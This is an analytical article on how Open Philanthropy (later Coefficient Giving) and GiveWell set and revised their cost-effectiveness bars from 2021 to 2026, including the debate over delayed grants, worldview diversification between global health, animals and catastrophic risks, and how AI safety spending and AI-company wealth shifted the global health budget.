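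The new factor is fairly uncertain. Different researchers looked at different grants in the two exercises, and Coefficient Giving could not tell what caused the larger disagreement. The most likely source is its grants for policy and research, which require guesses about the chance of success and how long the effects will last. GiveWell places less weight on such comparisons because estimates for speculative work depend heavily on assumptions that are hard to check.

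The revision matters when comparing the 2021 bar with the bar of about 1,000x that Coefficient Giving returned to in July 2026. The 2026 column below assumes that cash still counts as 119x, which fits Coefficient Giving's published equivalences.

| Step in the conversion | November 2021 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash benchmark in the funder's units | 119x | 119x |
| Share of benefits from health | 50% | 77% |
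| Adjustment for the extra weight on health | 1.125 | 1.19 |
| Adjustment for different estimation methods | 1 | 1.6 |
| A bar of 1,000x in GiveWell's units | about 7.5x | about 4.5x |

The bar is still 1,000x, but a charity recommended by GiveWell can now meet it with a GiveWell score 40% lower than it needed in 2021, while a research grant that Coefficient Giving's own staff assess still needs the same score it did then.

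GiveWell changed its benchmark in November 2025, but a score of 6x means much the same before and after, so the change does not explain the difference. According to GiveWell (2026), the old benchmark, GiveDirectly's main cash programme, produced about 0.003 units of value per dollar. The new benchmark, the cost of doubling consumption for someone living on $2.15 a day, also comes to about 0.003 units per dollar.

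However, GiveWell now considers GiveDirectly's programme three to four times as cost-effective as it previously did. In 2021, a grant at the bar was expected to do seven or eight times as much good as giving the money to GiveDirectly. In 2026, a grant at 4.5x would do only 1.1 to 1.5 times as much good, although GiveWell's own bar is somewhat higher, at 6x since May 2026.

### The $300 million allocation and the argument over waiting

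The week after the framework post, Berger announced $300 million for GiveWell's 2021 recommendations, up from $100 million the year before, and tentative plans for $500 million a year in 2022 and 2023. The first grants included $27 million for bednets in two Nigerian states and $20 million for treating malnutrition in five countries, neither of which GiveWell had funded before that year.

Berger preferred to plan a fixed amount of funding rather than fund everything that cleared a fixed bar. He reasoned that if GiveWell unexpectedly found $5 billion of grants above the bar instead of $500 million, Open Philanthropy's other programmes would probably find more good grants too, and the bar should rise. Funding everything at the old bar would leave too little for the other programmes. Planning ahead also gave GiveWell time to hire researchers and investigate new programmes. He reserved the right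 to change the amounts if the funder's assets changed substantially.

GiveWell could not spend so much at once. It forecast in *We aim to cost-effectively direct around $1 billion annually by 2025* (2021) that it might have $560 million to direct that year but would find only $400 million of grants at 8 times cash or better. It planned to spend about $50 million of the remainder on grants between 5 and 8 times cash, and to hold back $110 million of Open Philanthropy's money. GiveWell thought this was clearly better than giving the $110 million to GiveDirectly immediately, because spending it later at 5 times cash would do as much good as giving GiveDirectly $550 million.

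Joe Huston, GiveDirectly's managing director, objected that GiveWell was "thinking too small", underestimating what is lost by waiting and ignoring the perspectives of people in poverty (Beasley, 2021, *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later*). Huston said GiveDirectly had received nothing from GiveWell since 2015 and had not expected to this time, but he was concerned that a leading charity evaluator was telling donors that good opportunities had run short. Brian Mittendorf, a professor of nonprofit accounting, thought GiveWell deserved credit for openly explaining a practice that other organisations keep quiet about.

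The sum in dispute turned out to be small, because GiveWell spent about $280 million of the $300 million and had roughly $20 million left to carry over, as Arjmand (2022) told its board in March in *Update on GiveWell's strategy*. GiveWell's later research gives Huston's argument some support. If cash transfers are worth three to four times what GiveWell then believed, and its estimates for other programmes hold, $110 million in immediate cash transfers would have done 60 to 80% as much good as the same money spent later at 5x, rather than the 20% GiveWell had assumed.

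### How readers received the framework

The rollover drew far more attention than the framework. The post on the framework got two comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in cost-effective giving. One reader suggested explaining who "we" meant, and the other found the reasoning useful for personal decisions about health and savings.

Berger and Favaloro presented the framework to development economists on 12 January 2022 at a Center for Global Development seminar, *Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritization Framework* (2022). The discussant, the economist Eva Vivalt, wanted to see detailed estimates of the value of giving now versus later. Berger said that Open Philanthropy planned to publish its analysis within a couple of months, according to Beasley's *3 ways evidence-minded donors can prioritize their giving* (2022). Favaloro told the seminar that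 GiveWell's new donors were lowering the cost-effectiveness of its last grant by 20 to 30%, so GiveWell could "be less picky".

Most coverage focused on the moral weights. Devex's *Open Philanthropy’s new rules of giving*, a newsletter item for people working in development, described the update as giving more weight to life expectancy relative to income and did not mention the bar. The first long critique, which the Happier Lives Institute published that July, also focused on the weights.

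### The 2022 cut and the sensitivity of GiveWell's grants

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about 40% between the end of 2021 and July 2022 because share prices dropped. Moskovitz's fortune was concentrated in technology companies. Axios' *Philanthropy in the age of crypto* (2021) had put his stake in Asana alone at $7 billion, on top of his Facebook shares. Berger and Favaloro set the 2022 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations at $350 million, which was $50 million more than in 2021 but $150 million less than planned.

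The bar rose to between 1,100x and 1,200x, partly because of the lost assets and partly because GiveWell was finding more grants than Open Philanthropy had expected. It was on track to find at least $600 million of grants at 8 times cash or better, compared with the expected $430 million.

GiveWell's charities have the most to lose from a higher bar because their work is highly elastic, meaning they can absorb much more money before its cost-effectiveness falls far. Berger and Favaloro compare a charity that distributes bednets with one that researches malaria treatments. The first $10 million for bednets might achieve 1,100x and the next $10 million 1,000x, because the charity can move on to a region with only slightly less malaria. For research, the first $10 million might achieve 2,000x and the next only 500x, since few suitable scientists are available to hire. Raising the bar from 950x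 to 1,050x would halve the bednet charity's funding but leave the research charity's unchanged, because its first $10 million would still be far above the bar and its second was already far below.

The 2021 curve shows the same sensitivity. Raising the bar by 10% reduces the amount worth spending by 22% with an eta of 0.375, compared with 9% with an eta of 1. The effect on Open Philanthropy's own contribution is larger because other donors also fund GiveWell's charities. Suppose those charities could use $600 million at a given bar and other donors gave $250 million of it. A 22% fall in the total would be about $130 million. If the other donors gave as before, the whole cut would come out of Open Philanthropy's $350 million, reducing it by 38%. Berger and Oehlsen later gave this as a separate reason for the sensitivity, since other donors already cover GiveWell's best grants and Open Philanthropy's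 money goes to the ones nearest the bar.

The model behind the 2022 decision was consistent with anything from $250 million to $450 million, and Open Philanthropy chose the middle. It committed to the amount in advance so that other donors would not worry that their gifts merely replaced its own. It calculated that giving $100 million too much or too little would do only as much harm as wasting $5 million. Near the best allocation, a dollar does almost equal good wherever it goes, so misallocating some dollars loses little good overall, although a $100 million error would affect the recipients much more.

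Commenters on the forum's copy of *Update on our planned allocation to GiveWell’s recommended charities* asked whether the portfolio was basically just Facebook stock and whether Open Philanthropy would publish its spending model. Berger and Favaloro now hoped to publish the model within the next year.

GiveWell's funding surplus had become a shortage in about six months. It had a pipeline of up to $750 million in grants at least 6 times as cost-effective as cash transfers but expected to raise only $500 million to $600 million, so it planned to increase its bar from 6x to 10x. Under the 2021 conversion, 10x is about 1,340x in Open Philanthropy's units, above Open Philanthropy's new bar of 1,100x to 1,200x. Open Philanthropy's principle of equal marginal returns therefore favored giving GiveWell more, though the gap was well within the margin of error of either figure.

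Berger told other donors that GiveWell's last grant that year would do about 20% more good than the last grant of 2021. He and his wife planned to give half of a fund they had been saving for an exceptional opportunity. He also felt "some responsibility for the gap", because he thought talk of $500 million a year and of unspent money had led some donors to hold back. He still believed Open Philanthropy had been right to share its projections with GiveWell, but said it should have done more to stress that its plans were tentative. That December, GiveWell withdrew its forecast of directing $1 billion a year by 2025, partly because of Open Philanthropy's smaller allocation.

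## The bar and the division of money with AI and other catastrophic risks

AI safety grants have never had to meet the 1,000x bar. In 2021 Open Philanthropy applied the bar only to benefits for humans within GHW, and handled farm animals and the far future through worldview diversification. The bar and the AI budget still affect each other because both portfolios spend the same donors' money. If more of that money goes to catastrophic risks, GHW has less to spend and turns down its weakest grants, which raises its bar.

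No published account shows that the 2021 bar itself changed how much money went to AI. Berger said in 2021 that the longtermist team was spending well under its budget because it could not find enough to fund, so a different GHW bar would probably have made little difference to that team. Berger (2023) reports in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that, through 2022, GHW received about 70% of Open Philanthropy's funding and the longtermist portfolio about 30%.

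### The case for separate budgets

Berger explained worldview diversification in 2021 with the example of caged chickens. On one view, a day of suffering in a cage matters about as much for a chicken as for a person. On another, no amount of chicken suffering outweighs any human experience. If a funder unsure between them gives each view a probability and calculates the expected value of every grant, it ends up giving either all its money to chickens or none, depending on probabilities that are mostly guesses. For example, if a campaign for chickens prevents 1,000 times as many days of suffering per dollar as a programme for people, even a 1% chance that the first view is right gives the campaign ten times the expected value.

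Berger thought both results were misguided. He preferred to give each view a share of the money and look for the best grants within that share. He had no rigorous justification for this, but he trusted philosophical arguments less than his sense that neither extreme could be right. The far future raises the same problem, since so many people might live in it that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh any benefit to people alive today.

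Open Philanthropy used three worldviews, focused on humans today, animals, and the long term. Berger wanted to keep the number small, because a funder that splits its budget at every disagreement can no longer compare causes. His colleagues had estimated that advocacy for economic growth was roughly as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, so it could compete under the GHW bar. If the estimate had been a million times higher, he might have given growth its own share of the budget, perhaps 20%.

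A funder can therefore stop measuring a cause on the common scale because its estimated value there is too high. This protects the funder from one badly mistaken estimate, but limits the funder's gain when an enormous estimate is correct.

### Karnofsky's tiers

The longtermist portfolio had a separate bar, which was not expressed as a multiple. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the Future Fund, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how much to raise its bar. Karnofsky (2023) described the result in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*.

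Team leads ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-linked funders. They compared grants by asking which of two they would choose if they could make only one, using rough estimates of impact and a good deal of intuition. Karnofsky merged the lists and divided the grants into tiers.

Karnofsky worked out a budget by assuming that longtermist work would receive 30–50% of all the funder's money. With a real return of 5% a year, spending about 8% of the starting capital annually would exhaust it in 20 years, and 5.5% would exhaust it in 50. He compared this budget with the cost of funding everything down to each tier, and settled on funding tier 4 and above, plus tier 5 grants that met certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate. By dollar value, about 40% of the portfolio's recent grants would have reached tier 4, and 70%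 would have reached tier 5. He estimated that 55% would still qualify.

Karnofsky agreed that the ideal method would estimate the value per dollar of each grant, perhaps as a reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. He had tried this and seen others try, but he had never found the results convincing enough to override his informal judgement. Doing it well would take far more time, and he thought staff should spend that time finding and assessing grants.

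Both bars depend on what the funder can afford, but an outsider can estimate whether a malaria programme averts a DALY for $100, and cannot tell whether a research group belongs in tier 4 without knowing which grants are already there. One commenter asked Karnofsky to publish the tiers, pointing out that GiveWell and Open Philanthropy's global health staff were much more open about their standards, and said the uncertainty made it harder to start new longtermist organisations. Others worried that readers would mistake a ranking of grants for a ranking of organisations. Staff at several grantees, including Rethink Priorities and Lightcone, were willing to have their own tiers made public.

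### How the GHW bar doubled in 2023

By the autumn of 2022 the longtermist teams could use more money, just as the funder had less of it. Open Philanthropy began to review how it divided funds between the portfolios. The GHW bar then changed three times in under four years:

| Date | GHW bar | Commitment to GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | about 1,000x | $300 million for 2021 |
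| July 2022 | 1,100–1,200x | $350 million for 2022 |
| October 2023 | slightly over 2,000x | $300 million over three years |
| December 2025 | about 2,000x | $175 million for 2026 |
| July 2026 | about 1,000x | $1 billion for 2026, including the $175 million |

At 2,000x, a health grant had to avert a DALY for about $50, half the cost allowed in 2021. Berger and Oehlsen gave three reasons for raising the bar. The funder's assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. It planned to spend less on GHW than it had expected, partly because of better opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks. It had also found more grants with high returns through its newer GHW programmes, such as air quality in South Asia and global health research.

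They did not say how much each reason contributed, but the loss of assets probably explains little of the rise after July 2022. The bar of 1,100–1,200x already accounted for a 40% fall in assets. By October 2023 the loss had shrunk to about a third, so the funder was slightly richer than when it set that bar. Unless the 2022 adjustment was much too small, most of the later increase came from the new division of money and the better GHW grants.

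GiveWell's charities bore much of the cut because many of their grants were close to the bar. Open Philanthropy's other GHW programmes were more protected. GiveWell (2023) told its donors that about 75% of the money Open Philanthropy expected to spend on those programmes in 2024 was already committed. The higher bar mattered most when Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to start a new programme. Berger and Oehlsen expected to keep making some individual grants that they thought fell below the bar.

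The funder explained the shift towards catastrophic risks more fully the following March. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, wrote that the review had favoured giving additional money to that portfolio, for three reasons:

- A smaller total budget should reduce GHW spending more, because catastrophic-risk grants are more spread out, with some far above the bar and others far below.
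- Open Philanthropy had expected the FTX Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars. Its collapse cut expected funding for the field by more than half. If returns are logarithmic, halving the money in a field doubles the good done by the next dollar.
- Rapid progress in AI had made the problem seem more important to Berger, and governments had become more willing to act. Public attention had grown too, but few other philanthropists were paying for the work.

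The first reason assumes that both portfolios should tighten their standards together, which requires some exchange rate between them. The earlier budgets imply one, but Berger did not state it. The FTX argument is more precise, but it depends on a forecast that he called very wrong in hindsight. If the expected billions were never likely to arrive, the field had been short of money all along, and Open Philanthropy should probably have been giving it more.

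Tuna and Moskovitz had the final say, since Open Philanthropy only recommends how they should spend their money. The plan was to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, while keeping the stricter standard adopted after FTX. That spending had not increased much by the end of 2023, because Open Philanthropy first had to hire more staff. The portfolio's grants had grown more than sevenfold from 2019 to 2022, while its programme staff had only doubled. The cut to GiveWell's allocation therefore came before most of the planned growth in catastrophic-risk grants.

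### AI spending grows and the bar stays near 2,000x

The growth in AI spending is clearest in technical AI safety, research on making AI systems behave as intended. The funder's grants in this area rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The technical AI safety team alone therefore gave more in 2025 than the $100 million a year set aside for GiveWell's recommendations. The letter gives no total for all AI work, which also includes policy and training.

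Berger had spent most of his career on global health and was at first sceptical that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. In the letter he wrote that he had begun each recent year half expecting AI progress to slow, but that continued fast progress now looked like the default. He also warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff could do more good in the long run by helping build new organisations than by quickly expanding grants to existing ones.

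Meanwhile Good Ventures' assets had grown by about 50% since the end of 2023. If spending on the same set of grants had grown as fast and returns were logarithmic, the GHW bar would have fallen by a third, to around 1,400x. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving lowered it only from about 2,100x to 2,000x. The drop was smaller partly because new funds for economic growth and for reducing lead poisoning had found more grants above the bar. Coefficient Giving did not say in its announcement how it had divided the extra money between GHW and catastrophic risks, so outsiders cannot tell how much the growth in AI grants also helped to keep the bar high.

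The $175 million for GiveWell was a little over 10% of planned giving for 2026. Berger thought that safer grants with better evidence deserved some extra support as a form of worldview diversification within GHW. Otis Reid, who runs the GHW portfolio, disagreed because he thought the cost-effectiveness comparison already captured those grants' advantages.

### Why the bar fell back to 1,000x

Seven months later Coefficient Giving halved the bar and raised GiveWell's allocation for 2026 to $1 billion, a one-off surge. It did so mainly because it expected much more money for global health in the future, from Good Ventures and from other donors.

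If those donors will soon fund most of the best programmes, a dollar saved for later will have to go to something less cost-effective, so the funder can do more good by spending it now. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions, so early grants may help them use later donations well.

Coefficient Giving did not identify the expected donors, but said that much of the money depended on some extremely volatile assets. Press coverage linked the money to AI companies. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported an estimate that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to about $37 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends a year. Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's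 executives and a likely channel for much of the money.

Faster AI progress was a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving thought that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make humanity massively richer and reduce the need for global health giving. A fixed amount of money for global health would therefore do more good if spent sooner. This argument assumes that the new wealth would reach the people bednets and vaccines now help. The risk of a catastrophe is also a reason to spend early, because money saved for later might help nobody, but Coefficient Giving did not make that argument. Berger and Reid disagreed about how soon such changes might come.

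The third reason was that Good Ventures had long wanted to give faster, and the funder was now more willing to defer to it.

AI has therefore pushed the GHW bar in both directions. In 2023, the case for work on AI risk helped to raise the bar by drawing money away from GHW. In 2026, the prospect of rapid AI progress helped to lower it, and the expected fortunes of people at AI companies very probably did too. Coefficient Giving said it was still rapidly expanding its AI work, so the July decision was not a transfer from AI back to global health. Smith reported that by September Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, compared with just over $1 billion in 2025.

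The surge could turn out to be a mistake if the new donations never come. Coefficient Giving would then have spent money on grants at 1,000x that it might have saved for grants at 2,000x, and each such dollar would have done about half the good it could have, before counting investment returns. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) breaks the uncertainty into three parts: what the donors' assets will be worth, how much of them the donors will soon give away, and how much of that will go to global health and wellbeing. Coefficient Giving thought the total was as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero, and preferred to act now and adjust later.

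The two organisations' bars still did not match. GiveWell's bar of 6x is roughly 1,330x in Coefficient Giving's units, which suggests that GiveWell's last grant would do more good than Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient Giving said that if GiveWell did not lower its bar further, it would consider raising its own or moving more GHW money to GiveWell.

### Objections to the division

Vasco Grilo, a frequent commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued in 2024 that Open Philanthropy was neglecting animals. He estimated that campaigns pressing companies to treat chickens better did about 680 times as much good per dollar as the GHW bar required. He put GiveWell's top charities at one DALY averted per $100, or half the 2,000x bar. He then estimated that the chicken campaigns were about 1,370 times as cost-effective as those charities, after dividing by five to reflect Open Philanthropy's view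 that additional money for animal welfare does less good than the average.

The result depends heavily on how much a chicken can suffer or flourish. Grilo used an estimate by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, that the gap between the best and worst lives is about a third as large for a chicken as for a human. At the low end of its range, 0.2%, the campaigns would still be at about four times the bar. But Luke Muehlhauser, who had studied animal consciousness for Open Philanthropy, guessed in 2018 that a year of a chicken's life was worth anywhere from 0.00005 to 10 years of a human's. When Grilo made a similar argument under Berger and Oehlsen's 2023 post, another reader pointed out that at the bottom of this range the campaigns would be only half as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. Grilo then changed "almost any plausible assumptions" to "most plausible assumptions".

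Readers also warned that hundreds of millions of dollars could distort a small activist movement. Grilo replied that four recommended animal charities still needed money. The gaps he listed came to about $13 million for 2023, compared with the $100 million a year going to GiveWell. His figures are a good reason to fill those gaps, but they do not show that animal charities could use GiveWell's whole allocation equally well. In 2024 a member of Open Philanthropy's communications staff referred him to an earlier comment by Oehlsen and did not offer a different estimate.

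The bar has never covered animals, so Grilo's calculation does not show that Open Philanthropy broke its own rule. Overwhelming estimates of this kind led Berger to defend separate budgets. But if Grilo is even roughly right, keeping the budgets separate means giving up a great deal of good.

The philosopher Richard Chappell supports worldview diversification but thinks Open Philanthropy chose the wrong worldviews. In *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking* (2024), he argued that a budget for humans alive today has no good philosophical basis, because neither a being's species nor its date of birth should determine how much it matters. He proposed three replacements: reducing suffering in any species, reliably building humanity's capacities, and backing long shots with enormous potential benefits. Global health would belong in the second, because healthy people go on to work, raise families and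 help others.

This proposal would change what the bar measures, because a DALY averted would count mainly as a sign of wider benefits to come. End-of-life care brings few such benefits, so it would have to compete with animal welfare only on the suffering it relieves. One commenter thought the proposal would lead funders to favour people with more to contribute and to abandon those in extreme poverty. Chappell replied that saving lives is so much cheaper in poor countries that the priorities would probably change little. Another commenter objected that many people value saving a life for its own sake. Chappell doubted that this value could be coherently separated from the value of the life the person goes on to have.

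The second objection identifies a real drawback of his scheme. Open Philanthropy's method counts a healthy year as good for the person who lives it, and most supporters of global health charities would probably say they donate for the same reason. Chappell's version better defends global health spending against the competing claims of animals and the far future, but it depends on long-term effects that nobody measures well.

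One reader asked Berger and Oehlsen why they had chosen slightly over 2,000x instead of 1,800x or 2,200x, and whether they would share their analysis. Another asked whether money had moved towards catastrophic risks because good grants had finally appeared or because the funder had changed its priorities. A third suggested replacing worldview diversification with simple exchange rates between causes and more frequent rebalancing.

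In his March 2024 review, Berger answered the second question by saying that both had happened. He did not show how the funder had arrived at 2,000x. He expected to revisit the division of money before the end of 2026.
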